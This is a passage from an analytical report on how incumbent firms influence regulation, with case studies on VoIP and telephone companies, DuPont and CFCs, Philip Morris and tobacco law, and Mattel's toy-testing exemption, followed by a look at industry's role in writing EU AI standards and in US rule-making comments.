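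Telephone companies harmed VoIP entrants more directly in other ways. Verizon sued Vonage for patent infringement and won in 2007. Vonage paid about $120 million to settle, more than twice what it had reported spending on E911 by the 2005 deadline.

### What the telephone companies wanted on prices

"Equal burdens" had a different meaning in disputes over payments. Long-distance companies paid local telephone companies an "access charge" for starting or completing a call on their lines. This charge might not apply to calls that traveled partly over the internet, and Level 3 asked the FCC to confirm that a lower rate applied to them. InternetNews' *SBC Blasts Level 3's VoIP Proposal* describes SBC's objection that Level 3 would stop paying access charges while still collecting them from others. SBC also called a similar request by AT&T an "access charge avoidance scheme", according to Converge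 Digest.

SBC petitioned the FCC to exempt its own internet services, including VoIP, from the rules and government-set rates that applied to its old network. The FCC refused by four votes to none in early May 2005, two weeks before the 911 order, saying that granting the request would prejudge its wider review (InternetNews, *FCC Rejects SBC's VoIP Bid*). SBC had also not clearly defined the services it wanted exempted, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (*FCC Denies SBC Forbearance Petition*, 2005).

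None of these requests concerned safety, and the FCC's 2004 notice had listed 911 and access charges as separate questions. SBC wanted rivals to keep paying for its network and its own new services to be exempt from the old rules, so it was not asking for more regulation in general.

### When the telephone companies sold VoIP themselves

SBC bought AT&T in late 2005, took its name, and absorbed BellSouth a year later. By 2010 the new AT&T and Verizon, which had both resisted VoIP, were selling it to households over their own upgraded networks. They were also leading the campaign over how states should regulate it.

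Others had supported the hands-off policy before telephone companies promoted it. In July 2004 the Florida Public Service Commission (2004), the state's own regulator, argued to the FCC that internet-based services were interstate by nature, which would leave little for the states to regulate. At that time the policy mainly helped entrants. Around 2010 state legislatures began passing laws that barred their utility commissions from regulating VoIP, and within a few years more than half the states had done so. Supporters, including AT&T and Verizon, argued that customers could switch to cable or mobile phones and that old monopoly rules discouraged investment. Once telephone companies moved customers from copper lines to VoIP, the same laws prevented the commissions from regulating those customers' service.

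California's 2012 law, for example, barred the state's Public Utilities Commission from regulating VoIP unless federal law or a specific state statute allowed it. This removed much of the state's general power to investigate poor service and set repair standards. The main emergency duties remained, because the law preserved the state's charge for funding 911 and the commission's existing requirements on backup power, and the federal 911 rules still applied. The law expired in 2020, after an attempt to extend it failed.

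The FCC still has not decided whether VoIP is a telecommunications service. In 2005 that uncertainty hurt the entrants, which had no express right to use the emergency network. Later it helped large companies with VoIP customers, because they were not automatically subject to a carrier's duties. NASUCA (2022), the association of state utility consumer advocates, petitioned the FCC to classify VoIP as a telecommunications service. It said the protections at risk included network reliability, states' authority over public safety and 911, and controls on when a company may end a service. Charter, a cable company that had entered the phone business, also benefited from the uncertainty. In 2018 it persuaded a federal appeals court that its VoIP was an information service, so Minnesota's regulators could not regulate it.

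### Outages and backup power

Telephone companies had long had to report large network failures to the FCC. In 2012 the FCC extended a weaker form of this duty to interconnected VoIP. A VoIP provider must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes, could affect 900,000 user-minutes (such as 30,000 customers for half an hour) and cuts off service completely. On the old network, a serious deterioration in service could also require a report. The FCC had proposed to cover broadband networks and to count poor call quality as well, but did neither. Telephone companies and other providers had largely argued that voluntary reports would be enough.

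The change from copper to fiber also affects whether phones work in a blackout. A copper line carries electricity from the telephone company's building, which has backup batteries and generators, so a simple corded phone works when the house has no power. A fiber or cable connection needs electricity in the home. The FCC's *E911 Service* (2005) dealt with power loss only by requiring VoIP firms to include it among the limits they explained to customers.

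In 2015 the FCC went further. It required companies that provided home phone service over their own networks without powering the line to offer customers a backup that would last eight hours, and from 2019 one that would last 24. The rule did not cover companies such as Vonage that sold VoIP over somebody else's broadband, so this time the heavier duty fell on the firms with networks, both cable and telephone companies. But they could meet it by selling customers a battery, which moved the cost of keeping a phone working in a blackout from the telephone company to the household. The rule expired on September 1, 2025.

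### Retiring the copper

According to Next TV's *FCC Gets Earful on AT&T IP Petition*, AT&T petitioned the FCC about moving its networks to internet technology. It called rules that discouraged investment only by incumbents "irrational and counterproductive", and it asked the FCC to choose places where companies could try the change without the old regulations. AT&T also did not want the duty to connect with competitors extended to the new networks. The cable industry's association generally favored light regulation of retail voice service but wanted the FCC to keep overseeing those connections. Cable companies were newcomers to telephony and still had to exchange calls with the telephone companies, much as Vonage had.

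Verizon was the first to run into the practical problems of replacing copper lines. After Hurricane Sandy destroyed lines on Fire Island, New York, in 2012, Verizon asked regulators to let it replace them with Voice Link, a device that connected home phones to the mobile network. Voice Link did not work with fax machines or with many burglar and medical alarms. After residents objected, Verizon withdrew the request in 2013 and installed fiber.

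In 2016 the FCC adopted a test for companies that wanted quick approval to end traditional phone service. The replacement had to perform about as well, keep 911 and services for disabled people available, and work with important older devices. The test was a safety standard for the established firms' own new product. Since then the FCC has moved toward making it easier to retire the old networks. In March 2025 FCC staff waived several filing and notice requirements, and in July the commissioners proposed to remove or simplify many others. AT&T plans to retire copper in most of its territory by the end of 2029.

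California is a partial exception. In 2023, AT&T applied to end its obligation there to provide basic phone service to anyone who asks. The state commission refused in June 2024, finding that the company had not shown that others would provide the service. AT&T argues that few households still use the old service and that maintaining it diverts money from fiber. Fiber also has safety advantages, since water does not corrode it and thieves have little reason to steal it. Losing the old service would be riskiest for people who would have to switch to wireless with poor reception, or who rely on a medical alarm or a phone that works in a long blackout.

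## Other industries where established firms changed sides

Electric utilities and telephone companies owned networks that newcomers had to connect to. Makers of refrigerants, cigarettes and toys had no such control over their competitors, but DuPont, Philip Morris and Mattel each came to support strict rules for their own industry. Their histories only loosely resemble those of the utilities and telephone companies. DuPont fought limits on its old product and then led the market for the replacements. Philip Morris backed a law on cigarettes years before it sold e-cigarettes. Mattel never resisted a new technology, and its dispute was over who should test toys.

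### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and blew insulating foam. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

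DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, and meanwhile asked Congress to wait two or three years. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, trace how its position changed as the evidence, the politics and the market did:

| Date | Evidence | Politics and market | DuPont's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | A theory of ozone loss | Calls to ban CFCs in aerosols | Delay until research is complete |
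| 1980–83 | Predicted loss falls to 2–4% | Little pressure for new limits, flat CFC prices | Oppose limits, stop funding research on substitutes |
| September 1986 | Ozone hole over Antarctica, cause disputed | US regulators consider deep cuts | Cap world production |
| March 1988 | Measured losses over the northern hemisphere | Treaty signed, tighter limits likely | End production |
| 1990 | Link to chlorine well established | Substitutes close to sale | End CFCs, but keep one group of substitutes |

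The Montreal Protocol, a treaty of September 1987, required a 50% cut in CFC production by 2000. In 1990 governments agreed instead to a complete phase-out by 2000.

DuPont had a good commercial reason to support the treaty. The US ban on most aerosol uses had left American producers with too many factories, and CFCs were no longer very profitable. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, so even a market a fifth of the size could bring in the same revenue. Few companies could make the substitutes, which required hundreds of millions of dollars of investment. Customers would not pay for them while cheap CFCs were available, but limiting the supply of CFCs would create demand for the substitutes and raise the price of the CFCs still on sale. A DuPont manager quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* explained that chemical companies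 earn their profits when a product is new and again when it is being phased out.

In a 2007 statement to Congress, DuPont said the science led to its 1988 decision to stop making CFCs. An international panel had just reported that ozone was already disappearing over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont's Mac McFarland was the only industry scientist on the panel. Within a week of the report, senior managers agreed to end production. One executive later testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. But Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had in effect made the choice in 1986, when its officials knew how much it could earn from substitutes.

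Profit alone does not explain when DuPont changed sides. According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), the company's chemists had identified several CFC substitutes by the late 1970s, and it had spent about $70 million on this research. DuPont could have asked for a ban then and created a market for the substitutes years earlier. Instead it dropped the work when predictions of ozone loss became milder and the government lost interest. By 1986 its own scientists had calculated that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone, and its managers expected strict US rules if the industry did nothing.

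US regulators wanted CFCs phased out within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30. DuPont also favored the treaty partly because a US law might have been tougher. The science does not explain these preferences. *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace, quotes the company denying that the evidence called for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". The evidence and the threat of regulation probably determined when DuPont changed its position, and the substitutes made a treaty more attractive than further resistance.

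DuPont's treatment of its own new products supports this reading. One group of substitutes, HCFCs, still contained chlorine, though they did much less damage than CFCs. When environmental groups proposed limits on them, DuPont told Congress that it needed HCFCs for a quick transition. The argument was reasonable, since a shortage of substitutes could have kept CFCs in use for longer. But according to Falkner, its British competitor ICI, which had put more of its effort into chlorine-free HFCs, told its government that an early switch to those was feasible. European governments then pressed for earlier limits on HCFCs, except France, whose producer Atochem had followed much the same strategy as DuPont.

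Small producers, especially in developing countries, lost the most because they could not afford to develop the substitutes. Developing countries got a fund to help them switch, but not a requirement that the large companies license their technology. DuPont did not get everything it wanted either. Congress taxed the extra profits companies made as CFCs became scarce and scheduled a ban on the most widely used HCFC. Electronics makers switched to water-based cleaning or eliminated the cleaning step.

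The CFC phase-out was good for public safety. It helped heal the ozone layer, a recovery that scientists documented 30 years later, according to INSEAD (2026). DuPont's support helped because governments relied on the chemical companies to find substitutes. HFCs, one of those substitutes, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and DuPont later backed phasing them out too.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

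The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in March 2000 that Congress had never given it the power to do so. *Thank You for Regulating* (2014) cites research that found Philip Morris "aggressively pursuing" FDA regulation from 2000 onward. The company, which led the US cigarette market, worked with legislators on the bill that became the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of June 2009.

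UCSF researchers who read internal Philip Morris papers concluded that the company began supporting tobacco regulation as part of a wider effort to present itself as socially responsible (*Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image*, 2005). The company also ran polls that offered people a choice between two extremes, which made the public appear to support its position.

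Competitors suspected Philip Morris of another motive. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the bill, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The law imposed testing, reporting and advertising rules on every cigarette maker. Macedoni and Weinberger point out that Philip Morris could bear the cost of complying much more easily than the makers of small discount brands. Cost explains Reynolds's opposition less well, because Reynolds could afford the paperwork too. It had more reason to fear the advertising limits, which make it harder to win customers from an established leader.

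The law's scope also suited US cigarette makers. It banned clove cigarettes, mostly imports from Indonesia, but not menthol ones. Tobacco Journal International's *Signed sealed delivered* (2009) reports that Indonesian officials called this discriminatory and threatened to complain to the World Trade Organization. The menthol exemption did not favor Philip Morris over its American rivals, since Lorillard's main brand, Newport, was a menthol cigarette.

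The law's most important provision for e-cigarettes was the approval process for new tobacco products. A company must show that its product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health", and the FDA must decide within 180 days. Cigarettes already on sale in early 2007 did not need this approval. E-cigarettes came later and did need it, though they are probably much less harmful than smoking. In 2020 the FDA began regulating millions of e-cigarettes and other products already on the market, according to *Tobacco Products*, a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The agency has often missed the 180-day deadline.

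By then the cigarette companies were also selling e-cigarettes. Philip Morris's parent, Altria, now owns the e-cigarette maker NJOY and Helix, which makes nicotine pouches. Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) describes how both units sued the FDA in September 2026 over its approval rule and its delays. Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* reports that Reynolds's units, whose parent had fought the 2009 law, made the same complaint. They argued that their products wait for years while illegal Chinese ones flood the market. Altria's chief executive, Sal Mancuso, objected to a market where "bad actors are in a better position than responsible companies like ours" (Rogelberg, *Altria CEO says 'responsibility needs to be at the heart' of business*, 2026).

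Altria has not renounced the law, and its units rely on the 180-day deadline that Congress wrote into it. But a costly approval process protects a market leader only if competitors have to go through it, and many e-cigarette sellers ignored the process while Altria was paying for approval.

The FDA had already begun to loosen its approach. In May 2026 it authorized fruit-flavored e-cigarettes for the first time, from the company Glas. Smokers who tried them in a three-month study were much more likely to switch completely from cigarettes, but the fruit flavors did not do significantly better than tobacco flavor. Juul and NJOY had shown that their menthol products did (Perrone, 2026, *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*). The FDA did not require Glas to show this advantage because users have to unlock each device, which the agency thought would keep young people away.

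The same month, the agency decided to let companies launch some e-cigarettes and pouches before a full review. It skipped the usual public comment period and did not consult some of the officials who enforce the rules, according to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). Industry lobbyists close to the White House had complained for months about the FDA's commissioner, who resigned soon afterwards. *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) reports that current and former officials expected the policy to admit hundreds more products. In late September the FDA (2026) announced that it also intended to replace the approval rule, citing the illegal market and the lawsuit.

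Small firms also gained from the looser policy. The maker of Naked 100 e-liquids asked to defend the policy in court because a reversal could take its products off shelves (Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*). A Florida court stopped the FDA from blocking a brand of nicotine pouches because the agency had probably broken the law by requiring costly tests without studying their effect on small businesses (Law360's *FDA Rule For Nicotine Pouches Likely Flawed, Judge Says*). In 2009 the rules divided the industry, but by 2026 large and small companies both wanted easier approval.

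The effect on health is uncertain, because easier approval could help smokers switch to a less dangerous product but could also lead more teenagers to start using nicotine. Pediatricians, health groups and parents sued the FDA in July over the risk to teenagers (Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*). The 2009 law's effect on cigarettes has been weaker than its text. Congress called for graphic warnings on packs, but tobacco companies challenged the FDA's version, and in August 2026 an appeals court upheld a delay of the warnings (Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*).

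### Mattel and the 2008 toy-safety law

In 2007 several dozen companies recalled toys contaminated with lead, which can cause irreversible brain damage. Six of the recalls, covering more than two million toys, came from Mattel, the largest US toy maker, and its subsidiary Fisher-Price. That September the toy industry's trade association asked the federal government to require safety testing. The industry needed to win back parents, and large companies already tested many of their products.

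The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of August 2008 set strict limits on lead and phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic) and required outside laboratories to test products for children aged 12 and under. It let manufacturers use their own laboratories if the Consumer Product Safety Commission approved. Mattel pushed hard for this exception and spent more than $1 million on lobbying in 2008, according to Claims Journal (2009).

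The conditions for approval were fairly demanding. Ewell, a lawyer at the CPSC, set out the vote in Ewell (2009), in *Accreditation of Seven Laboratories As "Firewalled" Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies*, along with a staff memo that lists them:

- Using the company's laboratory must protect consumers at least as well as using an outside one.
- The laboratory must have procedures that protect its results from pressure by the company.
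- It must tell the CPSC immediately if anyone tries to hide or influence a result.
- Employees must be able to report such pressure in confidence.

Four senior staff members compared each application with these conditions by reading training records, manuals and organization charts. The laboratories also needed accreditation to an international standard, which requires re-examination at least every two years. All seven applicants belonged to Mattel. The staff rejected two of the tests the laboratories wanted to perform because of gaps in their accreditation papers, and recommended the rest. The commissioners agreed 3–0 and issued no press release. They approved two more Mattel laboratories in April 2010, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

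Smaller companies had to pay for outside tests, which cost from several hundred dollars to many thousands. The cost was largely fixed for each model of toy, so workshops that made few of each paid the most per toy. Reason's *Plastic Politics* reports that many small producers feared the law would put them out of business, although they often worked with low-risk materials such as wood and cotton. The Handmade Toy Alliance (2009), which represents such makers, objected that Mattel, which had recalled 12.7 million toys since 2007 for lead paint and other hazards, was now excused from outside testing. The CPSC delayed some of the testing rules for a year, and in 2011 Congress eased them for small-batch makers.

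Mattel's own laboratories may catch more faults than outside ones. Its spokeswoman said that the laboratories' staff work a few feet from the production lines and can test more than any other toy company. By September 2009 neither Mattel nor Fisher-Price had recalled another toy for lead. But two years is a short time, and the new lead limits and the embarrassment of 2007 could have prevented recalls without the company's laboratories. A fair test would compare the failure rates of Mattel's laboratories and outside ones on the same toys.

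Economic theory suggests that a large firm facing small rivals should favor outside testing. Mattel did better than the theory predicts, because the law required outside testing for its small rivals but let Mattel test toys in its own laboratories. Mattel had to pay for those laboratories, but it could spread the cost over millions of toys.

### Why these cases are famous

These three companies are not a random sample. A chemical company asking governments to ban its chemicals, or a cigarette company asking for regulation, is surprising and so more likely to be written about. When a company sends an engineer to a committee to get a test relaxed, the story is dull and often no outsider hears of it. Histories of firms that changed sides therefore probably overstate how often those firms wanted stricter rules.

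Suppose 100 established firms change sides, of which 20 campaign openly for a stricter rule and 80 quietly weaken one. If historians learn of half the open campaigns and one in 20 of the quiet cases, they will know of ten firms that wanted stricter rules and four that wanted looser ones. They would conclude that about 70% favored stricter rules, when the true figure is 20%.

The surviving records also depend on luck. Research on Philip Morris draws on documents that lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release, and few other industries have had to open their files. Maxwell and Briscoe relied partly on DuPont officials who volunteered their time and may have remembered their motives as better than they were. The CPSC did not publicize its vote on Mattel's laboratories, which became news only because reporters noticed it. The FDA's May 2026 policy was public, but the fact that its own staff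 had not been consulted came out only because two of them spoke anonymously to a reporter.

Falkner notes that DuPont and its competitors could have sabotaged the Montreal Protocol when national governments put it into effect, a strategy firms often use elsewhere. The ozone case is therefore a poor guide to how firms usually behave after a strict rule passes.

The choice of cases can also make firms look more self-interested than they were. Critics look for firms that profited from a rule they praised, so a company that backed a rule and lost money because of it is less likely to appear in a case study. The link between firm size and support for stricter rules in lobbying reports is less affected by both problems, because it does not depend on which stories people remember. However, it leaves out whatever firms do outside those reports.

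The end date of a history also matters. An account of Philip Morris ending in 2009 would show a market leader helping to tighten the law, while one ending in 2026 would include its parent's lawsuit challenging how the FDA applies that law. A fairer sample would start with a complete list of rules in some field, as Perlman's study of pesticide limits did, and follow each one for many years, including those that no company ever mentioned in public.

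## Who writes AI standards in formal bodies, and what companies ask for

Researchers can track the EU's AI standards as a complete set of rules from the start. In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their members are national standards organisations, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. CEN and CENELEC had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021.

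### What a company gains by following a standard

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level. The Act gives no figure for how much bias is acceptable, or for how closely training data must match the people a system will judge. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, so it does not have to defend its own choices on these points.

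The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, as the European Commission explained in its revised request to the two bodies. If a company that sells software for grading school exams followed a standard on data quality, the authorities would presume that it had met the Act's rules on data. The company would still have to show that teachers could oversee the software.

The presumption begins only when the European Commission has checked the finished standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. In February 2026 the Commission said it had not yet done this for any AI Act standard. The check is especially important because a company can help write a standard and then, in most cases, certify its own compliance with it.

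According to Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, two academics in Paris, the AI Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards as proof that a product respects fundamental rights. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters such as whether a toy is flammable. Discrimination is harder to test, and committees tend to prescribe a process rather than a required result. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that this "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". A company could complete every required step for finding bias and still sell a biased system.

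### Counting the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about each other. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added others from colleagues' posts and conference pages. In January 2025 it reported 143 people:

| Group | People | Share |
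|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the list. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on it. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one person on it.

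The list is incomplete and relies on what people write about themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias, but consultants, who find clients online, may be more likely than civil servants to advertise a committee seat. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the membership at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 members, and everyone on the list was really a member, companies and consultancies could have made up between 39% and 68% of the membership.

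The list alone therefore cannot prove a corporate majority, but the Commission conceded in the same response that there was one. It called the majority "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, which need industry's knowledge. It also said that there were clearly more experts from civil society than in its work on other safety laws.

A year later the European Commission gave a different picture, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Experts who cared about diversity may have been more likely to answer. The result may also depend on how the questionnaire classified consultants. Company employees alone make up 38% of Corporate Europe Observatory's list, so counting consultants as independent would turn its corporate majority into a minority. Consultants do not have to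 declare publicly whom they work for, so outsiders cannot tell which count is fairer.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's claim that it was not responsible for how the standards bodies worked. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that the Commission must monitor their work in detail, and in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

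In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission accepted the duty to monitor but not to publish. It argued that a standard becomes part of the law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the public has no special right to see drafts and minutes. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission declined to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because those rules would exclude the companies that make AI.

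The reply also described the Commission's own checks. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers who neither vote nor draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. Governments and the European Parliament can also object to a standard after publication.

These answers did not settle the matter for Anjinho. In April 2026 she asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives her decision of November 25. She found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of finished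 standards meaningful, but she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. Two days later she publicized the request in the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The decision concerned the Commission's supervision, not whether companies have too much influence. Its suggestions do not oblige JTC 21 to publish a list of members. Outsiders still depend on sources such as the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), edited by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), for reports on the committee's meetings.

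### Votes, editors and working hours

National standards organisations hold the votes on JTC 21, so a seat alone carries less weight. Each organisation decides its position in a national committee, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French and British committees and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch one. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position.

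Four European organisations represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. The EU funds them to take part, but they have no vote. One participant described hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, and then "you realise they all have the same line manager". The participant was anonymous and the observatory that reported the remark campaigns against corporate lobbying, so the account needs confirmation from another source.

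Some of that support comes from *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, for which the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about whether international standards could make large language models fairer. They deliberately chose people with different roles, including those who write standards, those who use them, and members of rival industry groups, so the interviews show the range of views better than how common each view is. Most of the discussion concerned ISO and IEC, the international bodies whose AI standards JTC 21 often starts from.

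Some interviewees described the same tactic of placing experts in several national committees because each country has one vote. One said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. These accounts explain how a group with a minority of seats could write most of the text, but they do not show that this happened.

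Not every large AI company uses this advantage. Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from formal standard-setting. Internet companies needed common standards for their products to work together, but an AI model works without a standard on bias, so these developers had little reason to learn the procedures and took part in faster industry groups instead. The influence that interviewees describe in formal bodies therefore belongs mostly to established software and hardware firms such as Microsoft, IBM and Huawei.

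The working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment has a convenor from Small Business Standards, the EU-funded group that represents small companies. The convenor judges when the group has reached consensus. Holding this post does not make up for small firms' shortage of staff, but it makes it less plausible that large companies simply control JTC 21.

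### A draft that companies wanted to keep

The best-documented dispute over a text concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. An expert who served on both the international and European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it as the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

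Other members objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act regulates products. They also objected that the international standards define risk as risk to the organisation. The expert said this definition would have let a company balance people's rights against its own profit.

The companies did not get what they wanted. JTC 21 agreed to go through the international text line by line, keep what suited the Act, and depart from it elsewhere. The Commission separately concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable because its idea of risk and its purpose differed from the Act's. The European text therefore moved towards treating risks to people more strictly than the version the companies preferred. This is the clearest case in JTC 21 where both the companies' preference and the result are known.

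Companies that sell in many countries had a legitimate reason to prefer a single standard, since it saves them money. Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic and Infosys as examples of companies already using ISO/IEC 42001. The preference also fits the theory that firms favor requirements they already meet.

The companies may still have gained from the dispute, because it delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted such delays to keep the work at the international level. But Roberts and Ziosi heard that committees were slow because efforts to include more people brought in members who could not attend regularly, and some reopened nearly settled questions. A delay is therefore weak evidence that companies deliberately slowed the work.

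Companies may have more influence before a text reaches JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory judged more than a third of the committee's planned standards highly similar to ISO and IEC documents. It could identify an editor for seven international standards, six of which had an editor from a company. The expert on both committees said that lobbying had kept many international standards to recommendations, which are much weaker than requirements. That is one person's account, but it suggests a different test of influence, which is to compare drafts of the international standards to see which requirements became recommendations, and at whose request.

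### The fast track

The Commission had wanted the AI Act's standards in 2025. That October CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to finish them by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would complete the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then make final comments on them before a public consultation. If the consultation went well, the national organisations would skip their final vote, and any comments would have to wait for the next edition.

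The small drafting group gives even more weight to the most active members, who are likely to be people whose employers pay for their time. Skipping the vote also removes national organisations' last chance to reject a text. If a trade union spots a loophole during the consultation, companies may be able to use it until the next edition. But the same rule would stop a company from weakening a good draft at the last minute, so whether the standard ends up stricter depends on what the small group writes.

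The AI Act lets the European Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so but might issue guidance to fill the gap, and would reconsider if it judged the finished standards unsatisfactory. This threat should make companies more willing to accept demanding standards, unless they prefer the delay.

### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

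JTC 21's standards concern high-risk systems, not the large general-purpose models that many of those systems use. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the makers of these models wanted the AI Act's rules to apply only to companies that used the models, and argued for this during the negotiations. The Act did give the makers duties, but left the details to a voluntary code of practice.

The Commission appointed independent chairs for the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions. Corporate Europe Observatory objected that the model makers had workshops with the chairs that nobody else attended. Such access gives companies a chance to influence the text, but we cannot tell from it which sentences they changed.

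When the final code appeared in July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said Meta would not sign it because it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google signed, though Google's Kent Walker warned about departures from EU copyright law and requirements that might expose trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach.

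Google and xAI thus objected more to the rules on copyright and disclosure than to those on safety. The safety chapter may have required little that they did not already do, as several developers had by then published their own safety frameworks. The companies may also have sincerely thought safety rules worthwhile and copyright rules harmful. Their positions on the finished code fit both explanations and are little evidence of how they affected earlier drafts.

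### Written comments in the United States

US agencies ask the public for written comments on proposed rules and publish most of what they receive, which gives researchers a much better record than JTC 21 does. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. After dropping short comments, duplicates and files without readable text, they used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

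The researchers tested for "information capture", in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match, and found the opposite. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups cited nine or ten. Businesses mostly cited websites, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Trade associations cited more legal and government sources than individual firms did, so companies may leave some of the formal argument to their associations.

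Of the 779 commenters whose organisations could be compared, more than half cited their own work at least once, but 38 made 55% of all such citations. The 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities.

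Citations are an imperfect measure of information. A company that describes unpublished test results gives regulators information that only it has, without citing anyone. The website category also mixes technical reports with blog posts. The study therefore shows that businesses do not overwhelm regulators with references, but it cannot rule out that regulators depend on businesses for facts. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether comments changed the rules, partly because many of the proposals had not led to any rules.

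Companies also influence policy through other channels. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how industry exerts influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, ten influence over academic research and nine information management. The experts worried mainly that industry would obtain weak rules or none, or rules that favored some policy goals over others. The interviews collected informed opinions about methods and did not trace any particular rule to a particular company.

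Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that in about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it did not change the binding text in response. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly from well-funded groups, and Love argues that they did so to protect their decisions in court. Other studies, though, find that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. To measure that influence on AI rules, researchers would need successive drafts, the comments on each, and a final rule to compare them with.

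## The standards that leading AI developers write for themselves

Formal committees work slowly, and several leading AI developers have mostly stayed out of them. These companies have instead written their own safety rules, and governments have begun to base laws on those rules.

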